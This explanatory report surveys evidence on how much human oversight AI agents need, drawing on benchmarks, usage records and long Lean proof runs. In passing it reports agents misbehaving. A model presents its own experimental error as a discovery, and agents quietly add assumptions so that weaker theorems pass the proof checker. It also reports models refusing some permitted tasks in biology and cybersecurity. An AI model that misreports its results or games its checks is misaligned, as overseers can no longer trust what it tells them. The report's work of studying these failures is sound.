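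A customer who wants 80% success from an agent like Opus 4.6, and cannot tell in advance which tasks it will complete, has to assign work in pieces of about an hour. A 14-hour job would then need 14 checks and produce about three failures to repair. Attempting the whole job at once would need only one check, but the result would have an even chance of being wrong. Splitting the job may also be impossible, because METR picks tasks that are hard to divide, such as debugging a system in which each repair exposes a new fault.

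The 80% horizon, which reflects more dependable work, has grown nearly as fast as the 50% horizon when measured in doublings. Between GPT-4 and Opus 4.6, it rose from 37 seconds to about an hour, roughly a hundredfold increase, or a little under seven doublings. The 50% horizon grew about 250-fold, or about eight doublings.

### Work that calls for judgement

Programs graded nearly all of the results so far, but they can check only some of what an employer wants. *METR Research Update* (2025) describes a small test from that year in which agents worked on 18 real tasks from two open-source software projects. Their code often did what it should, but the projects could not have used it as it was, because it lacked tests, ignored formatting rules or was badly written. The update notes that staff had read every task description and that the developers' discussions were public, so the agents were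 not missing any private information. Eighteen tasks are too few for the exact rates to mean much, but an automatic grader would have counted some work as finished that a person still had to repair.

Stronger models have not closed this gap entirely. In June 2026 METR ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no earlier public model had solved, but it occasionally misread subtle instructions. On a more open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success to pursue and which information to prioritise. METR's September assessment of Mythos 5.1 included tests of writing a report on open-ended research and reasoning about conceptual arguments. In November METR called Mythos 5.2 "a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks". It based that judgement mainly on a contest to train a small language model quickly and on information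 from Anthropic, which could also review and edit METR's text.

On 20 November 2026 METR published a broader update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). It added tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, and tasks with no clear right answer. In one, a model had to design a new evaluation of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the design. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review report, gives two results that are hard to reconcile: METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, yet METR rated the work of newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

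The rating and the staff's verdict can both be true if a design can narrowly meet a standard and still not be worth running. In that case, the rating shows progress, even though the verdict means METR could not yet delegate anything. In another of the new tests, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. Each attempt needs a qualified person to judge it, and qualified people may disagree.

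Progress may be uneven because answers are easier to check in some fields than in others. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that the recent speed-up was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a program can easily and reliably score answers for reinforcement learning.

According to Newsroom America, OpenAI also reported in November that its models did less well on real tasks from its employees than on METR's original suite. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) estimated that, at 80% success, the horizons derived from METR's chart were 33 times as long as those OpenAI reported from inside the company, and 41 times as long as Google's. However, Naam did not have measured horizons for these models and instead converted their scores on another index into METR's units, well into the range where METR considers its own suite unreliable. The comparison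 is a good reason not to apply METR's trend to real office work, but a weaker reason to doubt the trend within the range METR has measured.

### The Princeton study of reliability

Time horizons are based on average success. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University instead measured how agents behave when the same task is repeated, when conditions change and when things go wrong. Their February 2026 paper defines twelve measures in four groups.

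| Dimension | Measures | What the researchers did |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Same outcome; same types of action; same order of actions; same use of time and money | Ran each task five times under identical conditions |
| Robustness | Coping with faults; with a changed environment; with a reworded request | Injected tool failures with a probability of 20%, changed names and formats, and wrote five paraphrases of each instruction |
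| Predictability | Calibration; discrimination; Brier score | Asked the agent how confident it was after each task and compared the answer with the result |
| Safety | Compliance with rules; severity of harm | Had a language model look for broken rules and rate the damage |

An agent is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches its success rate, so that it succeeds on about 80% of the tasks for which it states 80% confidence. It discriminates well if it is more confident when it succeeds than when it fails. An agent that reports 70% confidence every time and succeeds on 70% of tasks is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a supervisor decide which results to check. The Brier score combines calibration and discrimination by averaging the squared gap between confidence and outcome.

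The overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and predictability. It excludes safety because high scores on these measures should not make up for catastrophes, even if an agent causes them only 1% of the time and behaves well otherwise.

Rabanser and colleagues tested 14 configurations of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models released between early 2024 and late 2025. The newest were GPT-5.2, at three levels of reasoning effort, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. They used two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, which involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service, where the agent talks to customers and changes bookings. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the team used only the other 26.

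Accuracy rose steadily over 18 months of releases, while reliability rose a little. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Agents that could solve a task often failed on repeat attempts. They tended to take the same kinds of action in each run but in a different order, and their costs varied a lot. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to attempt a task.

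The agents handled broken tools well, but many did worse when a request was politely reworded. Newer agents, particularly the Claude models, were better calibrated, meaning their confidence matched their success rate more closely. Discrimination, or how well confidence separates successes from failures, improved on τ-bench but mostly worsened on GAIA. On general tasks, the newer agents' confidence was therefore often no better at showing a supervisor which work to check. The newer agents also broke fewer rules than older ones. The most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

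The headline result depends partly on how the researchers defined reliability. They wanted it to be independent of capability, so an agent that always fails a task counts as perfectly consistent on it. Suppose an old agent always completes 20 of 100 tasks and always fails the other 80, while a new one always completes 60, always fails 20 and sometimes completes the other 20. The new agent is less consistent, but users can rely on it for three times as many tasks.

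Their formula for consistent outcomes makes this more pronounced. For each task it divides the variance of the results by $\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})$, where $\hat{p}$ is the share of successful runs, and subtracts the answer from one:

$$C = 1 - \frac{\hat{\sigma}^2}{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}$$

For results that can only be success or failure, the sample variance over five runs equals $1.25\,\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})$. The fraction is therefore 1.25 whenever the results are mixed, and an agent scores well only if all five runs succeed or all five fail. An agent that improves from one success in five to four in five gains nothing on this measure. The measure makes up a ninth of the overall score, so it cannot account for the whole result, and the findings on rewording and discrimination do not depend on it. But "reliability barely improved" does not mean that people could depend on the new agents for only slightly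 more work.

The study also does not cover models from 2026. Li and colleagues' later results for Claude Opus 5 come from a different test and measure, so they cannot show whether the gap has narrowed. They do show that the newer models still have a large gap between succeeding and succeeding every time.

### Tests on professional work

Several groups have built tests from work that people do for a living. Their success rates for late 2026 range from under 20% to nearly 70%, largely because the tasks and definitions of success differ.

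Epoch AI, a research organisation, tested AI agents on its own employees' work, including graphic design, data analysis and planning research projects. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, graded the output against the rubrics they would apply to a colleague. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the items on average. The paper calls that "still a failed task" because Epoch would have rejected or sent back every result. The number of requirements in a long task helps to explain why. If a job had ten requirements and an agent met each of them 65% of the time, independently of the others, it would meet all ten about once in 75 attempts. To meet all ten half the time, it would need to meet each one 93% of the time.

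A hurried supervisor might miss some of the failures. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length too low, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. The model then presented the missing answers as an important finding about the systems it was testing. A person could correct the limit in seconds, but only someone who understood the experiment would know that it needed correcting.

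Epoch also removed a task on making basic charts from the benchmark, because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable one in a single try, and the organisation now partly automates that step. Agents will keep failing a test that drops the tasks they have mastered, even while people hand over more and more of the work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) repeated the exercise in November with those two models and four others. None of the six met the employee standard.

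GDPx, which the research firm SemiAnalysis released in November 2026, is designed to be harder. It has 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, law, finance and biology. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports scores of 19.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 16.4% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 10.9% for Gemini 4 Carbon. The best score at the start of the month was 12%. Law and finance tasks earn either full marks or none, so a nearly perfect contract can score zero. Safety filters also lower the leading models' scores, because the models refuse some tasks in biology and cybersecurity. A refusal does not show that a model cannot do the task, but the customer still has to find a person to do it. SemiAnalysis needed 14 outside data companies to write the tasks, so creating the benchmark also took a fair amount of specialist work.

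ORGWorld puts agents through simulated nine-hour workdays in which their responsibilities change and they have to follow the organisation's rules without constant direction. EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of the days and Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4%, while 13 of the 18 models completed less than 20%. If the result of each day were independent of the others, Fable 5.2 would complete all five days of a working week about 16% of the time. Results vary too much between models for a single success rate to describe AI agents as a group. A company using the best model would need to supervise it much less than one using a typical model.

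Fable 5.2 scores 69.6% on ORGWorld and 16.4% on GDPx. Neither score measures the share of professional work that agents can do alone, because neither benchmark uses a random sample of paid work.

### What to compare an agent with

Few employers would keep someone who got half of their assignments wrong. METR replies that a 99% horizon would be much harder to measure than a 50% one, because it would require many more tasks, all of them very short. A few broken tasks would also spoil the result, since no agent can reach 99% on a set in which 2% of the tasks are impossible. METR expects horizons at higher thresholds to follow a similar trend, and the 80% figures so far broadly support this, but a similar trend doesn't show how long the tasks would be at 99%. Extending METR's fitted curve for GPT-5 to 99% gives a task length of about 30 seconds, though this is far from where the curve has good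 data.

People fail long tasks too, but most of these tests don't show it. METR times only successful attempts, so a "five-hour task" is one that took five hours for the people who completed it. Some of the others may have given up. The curve Ord reported for people falls more gradually than the one for agents, and it implies an 80% horizon only about 5% as long as the 50% horizon, an even lower ratio than Opus 4.6's. People, or at least contractors working on unfamiliar problems, therefore also have a wide gap between the length of task they can sometimes complete and the length they can complete reliably. Epoch's rubric describes what its employees' finished work must achieve, and a fairer comparison would also grade their first drafts.

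Even if agents failed only as often as employees, they would need more supervision. An employee who is stuck will usually say so and get help, but when an agent reports its own mistake as a discovery, only someone already checking its work will catch it. The Princeton measure of discrimination comes closest to capturing this difference, and it was mostly getting worse on GAIA.

The lack of colleagues also biases the tests against the agents. METR compares its contractors to new hires or freelancers, who know little about the project, and its agents start with equally little knowledge. In an office, an agent that fails a task alone might complete it after asking the right person one question. A test that allows no questions doesn't show whether a failing agent needed thirty seconds of help or needed a person to redo the work.

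Because mistakes in these tests have no real consequences, the results can understate how much human input agents need. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, whereas most jobs involve other people and goals that no program can score. An agent that deletes the wrong files in a test only lowers its score, but at work someone would have to restore the files and apologise to the customer. An employer has to plan for that damage, and may reasonably keep a person in charge of an agent even if it succeeds as often as an employee.

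## Usage records of how often people step in

AI companies' usage records cover real work, where mistakes have consequences and agents can get help. They show what people did while an agent was working, but often not why they did it or how the work turned out.

### How long agents run

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) drew on two sources. The first was Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, where the company can follow a session from beginning to end. The second was its public API, the interface through which other companies build Claude into their products. Anthropic sees separate tool calls on the API, such as running a piece of code or sending a message, but cannot reliably join them into sessions, so it studied a random sample of 998,481 calls. Privacy rules kept staff from reading the underlying records, so Claude read them and judged such things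 as how complex a task was and whether a person was involved. Staff checked its judgements against internal data where they could.

Anthropic measured the length of Claude Code's turns. A turn begins when the agent starts work and ends when it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed over the period. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. From mid-January the longest turns shortened somewhat, while the number of Claude Code users doubled within weeks.

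The growth was smooth, with no jump when a new model came out. Anthropic concluded that better models were not the only cause, and that users' growing trust, more ambitious tasks and product improvements probably contributed. Its argument that models could already handle more autonomy than people gave them is harder to support. Anthropic cited METR's 50% time horizon of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, but users may hand over shorter jobs because they want better than even odds of success.

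### Approving less and interrupting more

By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action. Experienced users switch this off more often. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 used it in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people who had used the tool around ten times.

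These two trends are compatible because approval and interruption are alternative ways to supervise. Someone who approves every action can refuse a bad one before it happens and rarely needs to break in. Someone who has switched approvals off can only stop the agent once it is under way. A rough count shows how much the switch matters. A typical session has about four turns of about ten actions each, according to Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026). A user who approved all 40 actions would make 40 decisions. A user on auto-approval who interrupted 9% of turns would make

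$$4 \times 0.09 = 0.36$$

interruptions per session, or about one every three sessions. The interruption rate has nearly doubled, yet the user acts far less often.

These records count how often people step in, not how long they spend supervising. An approval may take a second, and people may give it without reading the request. Someone who watches a 40-minute run without stepping in has spent 40 minutes supervising, but the records don't show it. Anthropic interprets the higher interruption rate among experienced users as a sign that they are monitoring actively, which is plausible, but it also notes that they may be attempting harder tasks. In addition, people who distrusted the agent probably stopped using it long before their 750th session, so the experienced group would look more trusting even if nobody had changed their mind.

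### When the agent stops to ask

Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops). Another 13% of stops were to clarify a vague request, 12% to ask for a missing password or other access, and 11% to get approval before acting. When people interrupted, 32% of the time it was to supply missing technical context or a correction, and 17% of the time it was because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much.

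Counting only interruptions therefore misses more than half of the times work stopped because the user or the AI needed something from the other. Answering a question also takes human time, and often knowledge that only the user has.

As Anthropic acknowledges, the pattern is weak evidence that Claude asks at the right moments, though it is what one would hope to see from an agent that recognises when a task is too hard for it. Some of the questions may be unnecessary, and features such as Plan Mode may prompt others. More importantly, the logged questions don't capture the cases where an agent should have asked but didn't.

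### Actions with a person in the loop

On the public API, 73% of tool calls appeared to have a human in the loop in some way, and 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required approval. Only 0.8% of actions, such as sending an email to a customer, appeared irreversible.

The 73% figure is probably too high. Anthropic's staff checked a sample by hand and found that Claude was nearly always right when it classified a call as having no human involvement, but it sometimes reported involvement where there was none. For example, it could mistake a customer's message that an agent was sorting for human supervision. Human involvement was lower on harder work, falling from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Approving each step is impractical when there are hundreds, so the longest runs, which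 have the most chances to go wrong, get the least step-by-step checking.

A rate of 0.8% per action also sounds smaller than it is. If irreversible actions were spread evenly, a run of 100 actions would include at least one with probability

$$1 - 0.992^{100} \approx 55\%$$

Human interventions probably cluster in certain products, so most runs have none and a few have many. Anthropic's sample cannot show whether this is true, because it contains single calls rather than whole runs.

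The sample has other limits. Anthropic could not tell whether an action was real or part of a test, and it believes that many of the most alarming ones, such as apparent data theft, were tests. A customer might also have employees who check everything an agent produces before it goes out, and the calls would not show those checks. Nearly half of the calls came from software engineering, where people can test a result before using it. Lawyers or doctors may have to redo much of the work to check it, and could be slower to let agents work with less oversight.

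### Who makes the decisions

In June 2026 Anthropic published another analysis of Claude Code, covering about 400,000 sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. This time a model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each to the user or to Claude. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what would count as finished, but only 20% of the decisions about execution, such as which files to change.

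A prompt from a novice at the task led the agent to take about five actions, while one from an expert led to about twelve. Sessions with novices reached what Anthropic calls verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for users at intermediate level or above. Verified success means that a model judged the session successful and found hard evidence, such as passing tests. Knowing the subject mattered more than having a programming job. Part of what looks like an agent's independence therefore comes from the skill of the person directing it.

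The analysis left out non-interactive use, where software rather than a person starts the agent. Anthropic describes this as a substantial share of activity. Human input per task is likely to be lowest in this kind of use, so both of Anthropic's studies of Claude Code probably overstate how closely people supervise the agent across all its uses.

### Code that no person is known to have read

Programmers usually submit a change to shared software as a pull request, which colleagues can comment on before someone merges it. Anyone can see the pull requests for public projects on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, so outsiders can check for human review without relying on an AI company.

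*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined about 33,600 pull requests that agents had opened in popular repositories, using a dataset collected in 2025. About 61% had no recorded review, 23% had reviews only from other AI agents, and 16% had some human participation. Amplifying, which publishes an index of coding agents, found that 54.5% of 268 merged pull requests from July and August 2026 had no human reviewer. The repositories in its sample belonged to an organisation or had at least ten stars. Because Amplifying counted only merged requests and chose its repositories differently, the two results do not show that human review has become more common.

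The rates in Amplifying's index also vary widely between products. People reviewed 79.5% of the merged requests from GitHub Copilot in these repositories, but only 32% of those from OpenAI's Codex. Differences in who uses each tool, and for what, are a more likely explanation for this gap than Codex being that much more reliable.

Someone may have checked a change even if no review was recorded. The person who asked the agent for the change may have read it on their own screen, and a maintainer can inspect a pull request and merge it without comment. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026), in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, give the same caveat for cases where one agent wrote the code and another reviewed it. According to research summarised in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), people who do take part often steer the agent rather than inspect its code independently. The paper also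 cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-written code than for code by people. Human review of agents' work may therefore be rarer but take more work when it happens.

*From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026) compared outcomes for 3,109 pull requests. Projects merged 45% of those reviewed only by AI tools and 68% of those reviewed only by people. The paper concludes that human involvement substantially improves outcomes, but the causation could also run the other way, since maintainers are more likely to spend time on a change they already want.

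Some checking happens after the code is merged, when a fault shows up. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites a study that used software to scan for likely faults in code and found that 22.7% of the problems agents introduced were still in the latest version of the project. It also cites work by Rahman and Shihab, who found that people changed agents' code less often than human code, but that a larger share of the changes were corrections. People can therefore step in rarely while an agent works and still repair its code weeks later, which a record of the original session would miss.

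### METR's assessment of research at Anthropic

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that, as of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged, and the typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. An engineer who once spent an hour a day reading code would need eight hours to read this much at the same pace, so people must be reading faster, reading a smaller share of it or leaving more to software. Anthropic now runs an automated Claude reviewer on proposed changes, and expects human review to become the bottleneck if people cannot keep up.

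METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October 2026, studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the team, equal to about two and a half full-time people, interviewed around 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic provided free use of its models. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that METR neither requested nor received direct access to the unreleased models.

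METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR would not have been surprised by a speedup of 1.3 times or 3 times. The main public evidence is an index that combines many benchmarks, on which progress had sped up 1.9 times. Other reasonable analyses of the same scores gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gave 1.4.

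The team guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the increase in pace. If the pace had doubled, for example, Anthropic without AI would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old rate. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own, although researchers described "signs of life". One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up and now try many more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest reason for the speed-up. Anthropic says people still decide which problems matter, which results to trust and when to abandon an approach.

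Ajeya Cotra, who did not work on the assessment, estimated what a doubling would imply for each researcher. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons that overall progress comes partly from more computing power, which had not sped up, so improvements in methods must be arriving two to three times as fast. If discovering them depends equally on labour and on computing for experiments, then

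$$\text{rate of discovery} \propto \sqrt{\text{labour} \times \text{computing}}$$

and labour must have become four to nine times as productive. Since ideas also get harder to find, Cotra settles on about ten. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff put their own speed-up at about 12 times. The agreement is suggestive, but people voted with emoji, and the formula is sensitive to its assumption: if labour had half the weight of computing, the same reasoning would give 8 to 27 times. Even a tenfold gain would be a fall in human hours per unit of research, and the total hours could still rise at a company that keeps hiring.

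Readers cannot check much of this and have to take the 80% largely on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information and removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it did so because the details could help other developers move faster. The missing material includes estimates of progress in methods and details of bottlenecks, which an outsider would need to judge how far people still limit the work. METR's conclusions still deserve more weight than a company's own statement, because METR controlled them and says where redactions mattered.

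### Whether fewer interventions mean fewer mistakes

Interventions by Anthropic staff in Claude Code fell from 5.4 per session in August 2025 to 3.3 in December, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reports that staff had been correcting, redirecting or taking over from Claude less and less for a year, and infers that "Claude writes code that works."

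The inference depends on how many mistakes people notice. If an agent makes $E$ mistakes per session and the user catches a share $d$ of them while it works, the number of corrections is $E \times d$. Suppose, for illustration, that every intervention corrects a mistake and that Claude made ten mistakes per session in August. Two very different Decembers would produce the same record:

| | Mistakes per session | Share caught | Interventions | Mistakes left |
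|---|---|---|---|---|
| August | 10 | 54% | 5.4 | 4.6 |
| December, if the agent improved | 6.1 | 54% | 3.3 | 2.8 |
| December, if people paid less attention | 10 | 33% | 3.3 | 6.7 |

Many interventions happen because the agent is slow, or because the person wants to do the next step themselves or has changed their mind, rather than because the agent made a mistake. A faster model would therefore be interrupted less often even if its work were no better.

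The doubled success rate may not be independent evidence that the agent improved. A Claude model judged which sessions succeeded. In the later series, which runs to May 2026, a session counts as successful only if the agent clearly did the task without needing corrections. A user who stops checking the agent's work can therefore raise the success rate.

Trust and habit almost certainly explain part of the change among ordinary customers, since auto-approval rises with experience and the longest turns grew smoothly between model releases. Easier tasks are a less likely explanation, because the estimated price of the average Claude Code session on a freelance market rose by 27% between October 2025 and April 2026. However, price is only a rough guide to difficulty, and these were customers rather than staff. Some checking has also moved to a later stage. Anthropic tested its automated reviewer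 on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs that had got past earlier checks and caused incidents on its website.

Some of the fall is likely real, because in controlled tests over the same months, models improved greatly on tasks where nobody could help them. Usage records cannot show how much of it is real, because that requires counting the mistakes that people missed. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) note that there is little data on how often AI-introduced errors escape human review. They propose that companies look back at how well their oversight worked, and rate this among the measures that take the most effort to collect.

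Another approach is to keep the task the same and measure how much human time it takes. METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned people to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Each participant had eight hours of active working time to make a training script run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, or 45% less time. Because assignment was random and everyone had the same task, trust, habit and easier tasks cannot explain the difference. However, participants could measure their results by timing the script, so they had little need to judge whether the agent's work was good.

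## Case reports of long autonomous runs and the people behind them

The most striking evidence that agents can work for days with little help comes from companies' detailed accounts of single runs. One successful run proves that an approach can work, but it gives little idea of how often it does, because the company knows the outcome when it decides whether to publish.

Most of the celebrated runs of 2026 were in mathematics, where software can check a finished proof line by line. This spares people a large part of the work, but they still have to do several other parts.

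### How a proof checker does a referee's work

Mathematicians have traditionally checked proofs by reading them, which is slow. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy $a^n + b^n = c^n$ when $n$ is greater than 2. According to Anthropic, Andrew Wiles presented a proof of it in June 1993, a reviewer's question exposed a critical gap two months into the checking, and Wiles spent a year closing the gap, partly with Richard Taylor's help.

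Lean is a programming language precise enough for a computer to do this checking. Somebody first writes the theorem's statement as code, using definitions from a library. A person or a model then writes a proof, often with the help of small programs that search for routine steps. Lean expands the result into a complete argument, and a program called the kernel accepts it only if every step follows from Lean's rules, its axioms or theorems it has already accepted. Lecture notes from MIT call everything outside the kernel "untrusted search". An agent can guess wildly because the kernel rejects bad guesses. In *Lean*, the language's chief architect, de Moura (2026), points out that the kernel is also small and that other programs can check an exported proof independently.

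The checker can also have faults. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a short bogus proof that Lean appeared to accept. When the security company's researchers asked for one byte of text at an absurdly distant position, Lean's logical definition gave an empty string, but its compiled code gave the whole original text. That made an empty string equal to a non-empty one, a contradiction from which anything can be proved. The fault was outside the kernel, and Lean's developers fully fixed it within five days. Anyone who listed the axioms behind the "proof" would have seen an extra one. Lean has had a fault in the kernel too, so its rate of false acceptances is very low but not zero. Careful teams therefore use a tool such as Lean's *Comparator*, which can also run a second, separately written kernel.

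Even a perfect kernel confirms only that the proof establishes the statement in the file. A person has to confirm that the statement is the intended one. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, gives a version of Fermat's theorem that looks right but is false, because it covers all of Lean's natural numbers, including zero, and $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$. This mistake is harmless because nobody could prove the false statement. A statement that is accidentally easier than the intended one is worse, because Lean will accept a proof of it.

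An expert can easily spot such mistakes when the library already has the definitions. People have spent years writing and checking Mathlib, the main library, but it has gaps. Contributors have needed more than 10,000 lines of new code just to state the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry.

### Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days

In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents produced the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. They took 11 days, wrote 13 million lines of Lean and proved about 29,500 intermediate theorems. One researcher, Tianyi Peng, gave the mathematical guidance in occasional remarks such as "Jacobian as a scheme sounds high priority". According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, a small team started the run, and people wrote no mathematics and no Lean except the one-line statement of the goal.

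The agents translated a known proof, following a later, simplified exposition of Wiles and Taylor's argument. They started from Mathlib and adapted 106 files from two human-led projects, one of which is Buzzard's own attempt at the theorem, funded for five years. *Prove2Me* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares this formalisation with the Liquid Tensor Experiment, an earlier one that took a community of volunteers and specialists about 18 months. The agents' work took far less human time, but Buzzard's project also aims to produce a library that people can read and reuse, which the agents did not attempt.

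Several early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after Anthropic moved them to Prove2Me, a platform that Peng and colleagues at Columbia University had designed. DAPLab (2026), the Columbia group behind it, describes the platform as a single tree of statements joined by proofs. An agent could look up which statements were still open and work on one without remembering the rest. Anthropic did not run a controlled comparison, so it is uncertain how much the platform contributed. But people had to notice that the first arrangement was failing and supply a better one.

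Agents did much of the supervision that a human team leader would once have done. Other agents usually checked that a statement was true before anyone worked on it. On the last day, one of them approved a false lemma, and another found the counterexample by calculating a case that the first had only reasoned about. Such mistakes slowed the work but could not end up in the finished proof.

People did the final acceptance test. Prove2Me had compiled each proof separately, so the team recompiled everything from source, then built it as one project and ran Comparator and a second kernel. Buzzard also tried to compile the code, ran out of memory, and told Anthropic that any endorsement would have to wait until the code compiled. Anthropic then gave Buzzard temporary access to a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. The proof was so large that an outsider needed the company's help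 to check it, although in principle anyone can check a Lean proof.

The proof will also need upkeep. According to an assessment by Claude that Anthropic published, an update to Lean and Mathlib had forced individual repairs to 5,672 of the 29,511 proof files. About two in five theorem statements in the files were word-for-word repeats. Mathlib would not accept the code in this form, and its volunteers already had more than 2,600 contributions waiting. Nobody needs to referee the proof for correctness, but anyone who wants to turn it into mathematics that others can use has a great deal of editing to do.

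### The classification of finite simple groups

Axiom Math, which builds mathematical AI, took on a longer proof in October. The proof establishes the full list of finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of symmetry, and took about 100 mathematicians roughly 15,000 pages. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that the company's engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of agents for 24 days and produced 43.1 million lines of Lean.

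The project's page, *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, names 31 people. If all of them had worked eight hours a day for the 24 days, the total would be just under 6,000 hours, or about an hour for every 7,200 lines. The true total may well be much lower, since few of the 31 are listed as core contributors, but it would still be far more time than a few remarks about priorities would take.

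Some of the time went on proofs that nobody had asked for, according to *数十agent，24天挑战数学界巨型工程，还揪出40年前漏洞* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet Machine Heart (机器之心). Axiom began with a plan of 108 milestones and about 380 tasks, and with earlier formal work that included some 1.2 million lines from a single project. Soon, when given a hard theorem, agents would add a convenient assumption and prove the easier version. The article compares this to showing that a bridge can carry a heavy lorry by assuming that its piers are strong enough. Lean correctly accepted these proofs because each followed from its assumptions, but Axiom had to delete tens of thousands of lines that rested on them.

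On 13 October the project almost stalled. Dozens of agents were still writing code, but they completed only one milestone that day. The kernel could verify every line they wrote, but it could not detect the lack of progress. Staff broke the remaining problems into smaller tasks and required the agents to explain how the pieces would combine into the theorem they needed.

The agents also found mistakes in the published mathematics. The most serious was in a 1986 argument by John Walter, for which they produced a counterexample. Walter's conclusion was still true, but it had to be proved another way. Axiom consulted two specialists in group theory, Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon, and the key idea came from a theory that Solomon had proposed in 1976. The agents then proved a new theorem that completed the proof, though Axiom's mathematicians later found a shorter proof that didn't need it.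 People thus contributed mathematical ideas to the classification work when the published argument failed, while the supervisors of the Fermat agents, which had a sound proof to rely on, mostly set priorities.

Weeks later, people had apparently still not finished checking the definitions that give the final statement its meaning. These take up about 5,600 lines, roughly one line in every 7,700. In November, Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional groups on the list. The best evidence that they are right is that the proof works, since a wrong definition would probably leave a real group off the list and make the theorem false. But a working proof would not reveal a definition so loose that it let in extra groups, because that would make the theorem easier to prove.

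### Navier–Stokes and the work that preceded it

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. In September 2026, OpenAI's agents proved that a smooth flow can break down under a smooth outside force, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. Such a proof is one of the official ways to settle the Navier–Stokes problem, which was one of the million-dollar Millennium Prize Problems.

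OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that staff heard rumours on 1 September that two Millennium problems had been solved, and set an unreleased model to work on all the open ones, along with some easier problems. They gave separate groups of agents different versions of the Navier–Stokes question. About 100 agents then solved a related problem about the Euler equations in roughly 50 hours. Staff took this as a sign that Navier–Stokes was the most promising target, moved agents over from the other problems and gave them the Euler solution. Partway through, they switched to a further-trained version of the model. They also encouraged the groups to try different approaches and used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to pass the best ideas between groups. The group that found the proof had received this help.

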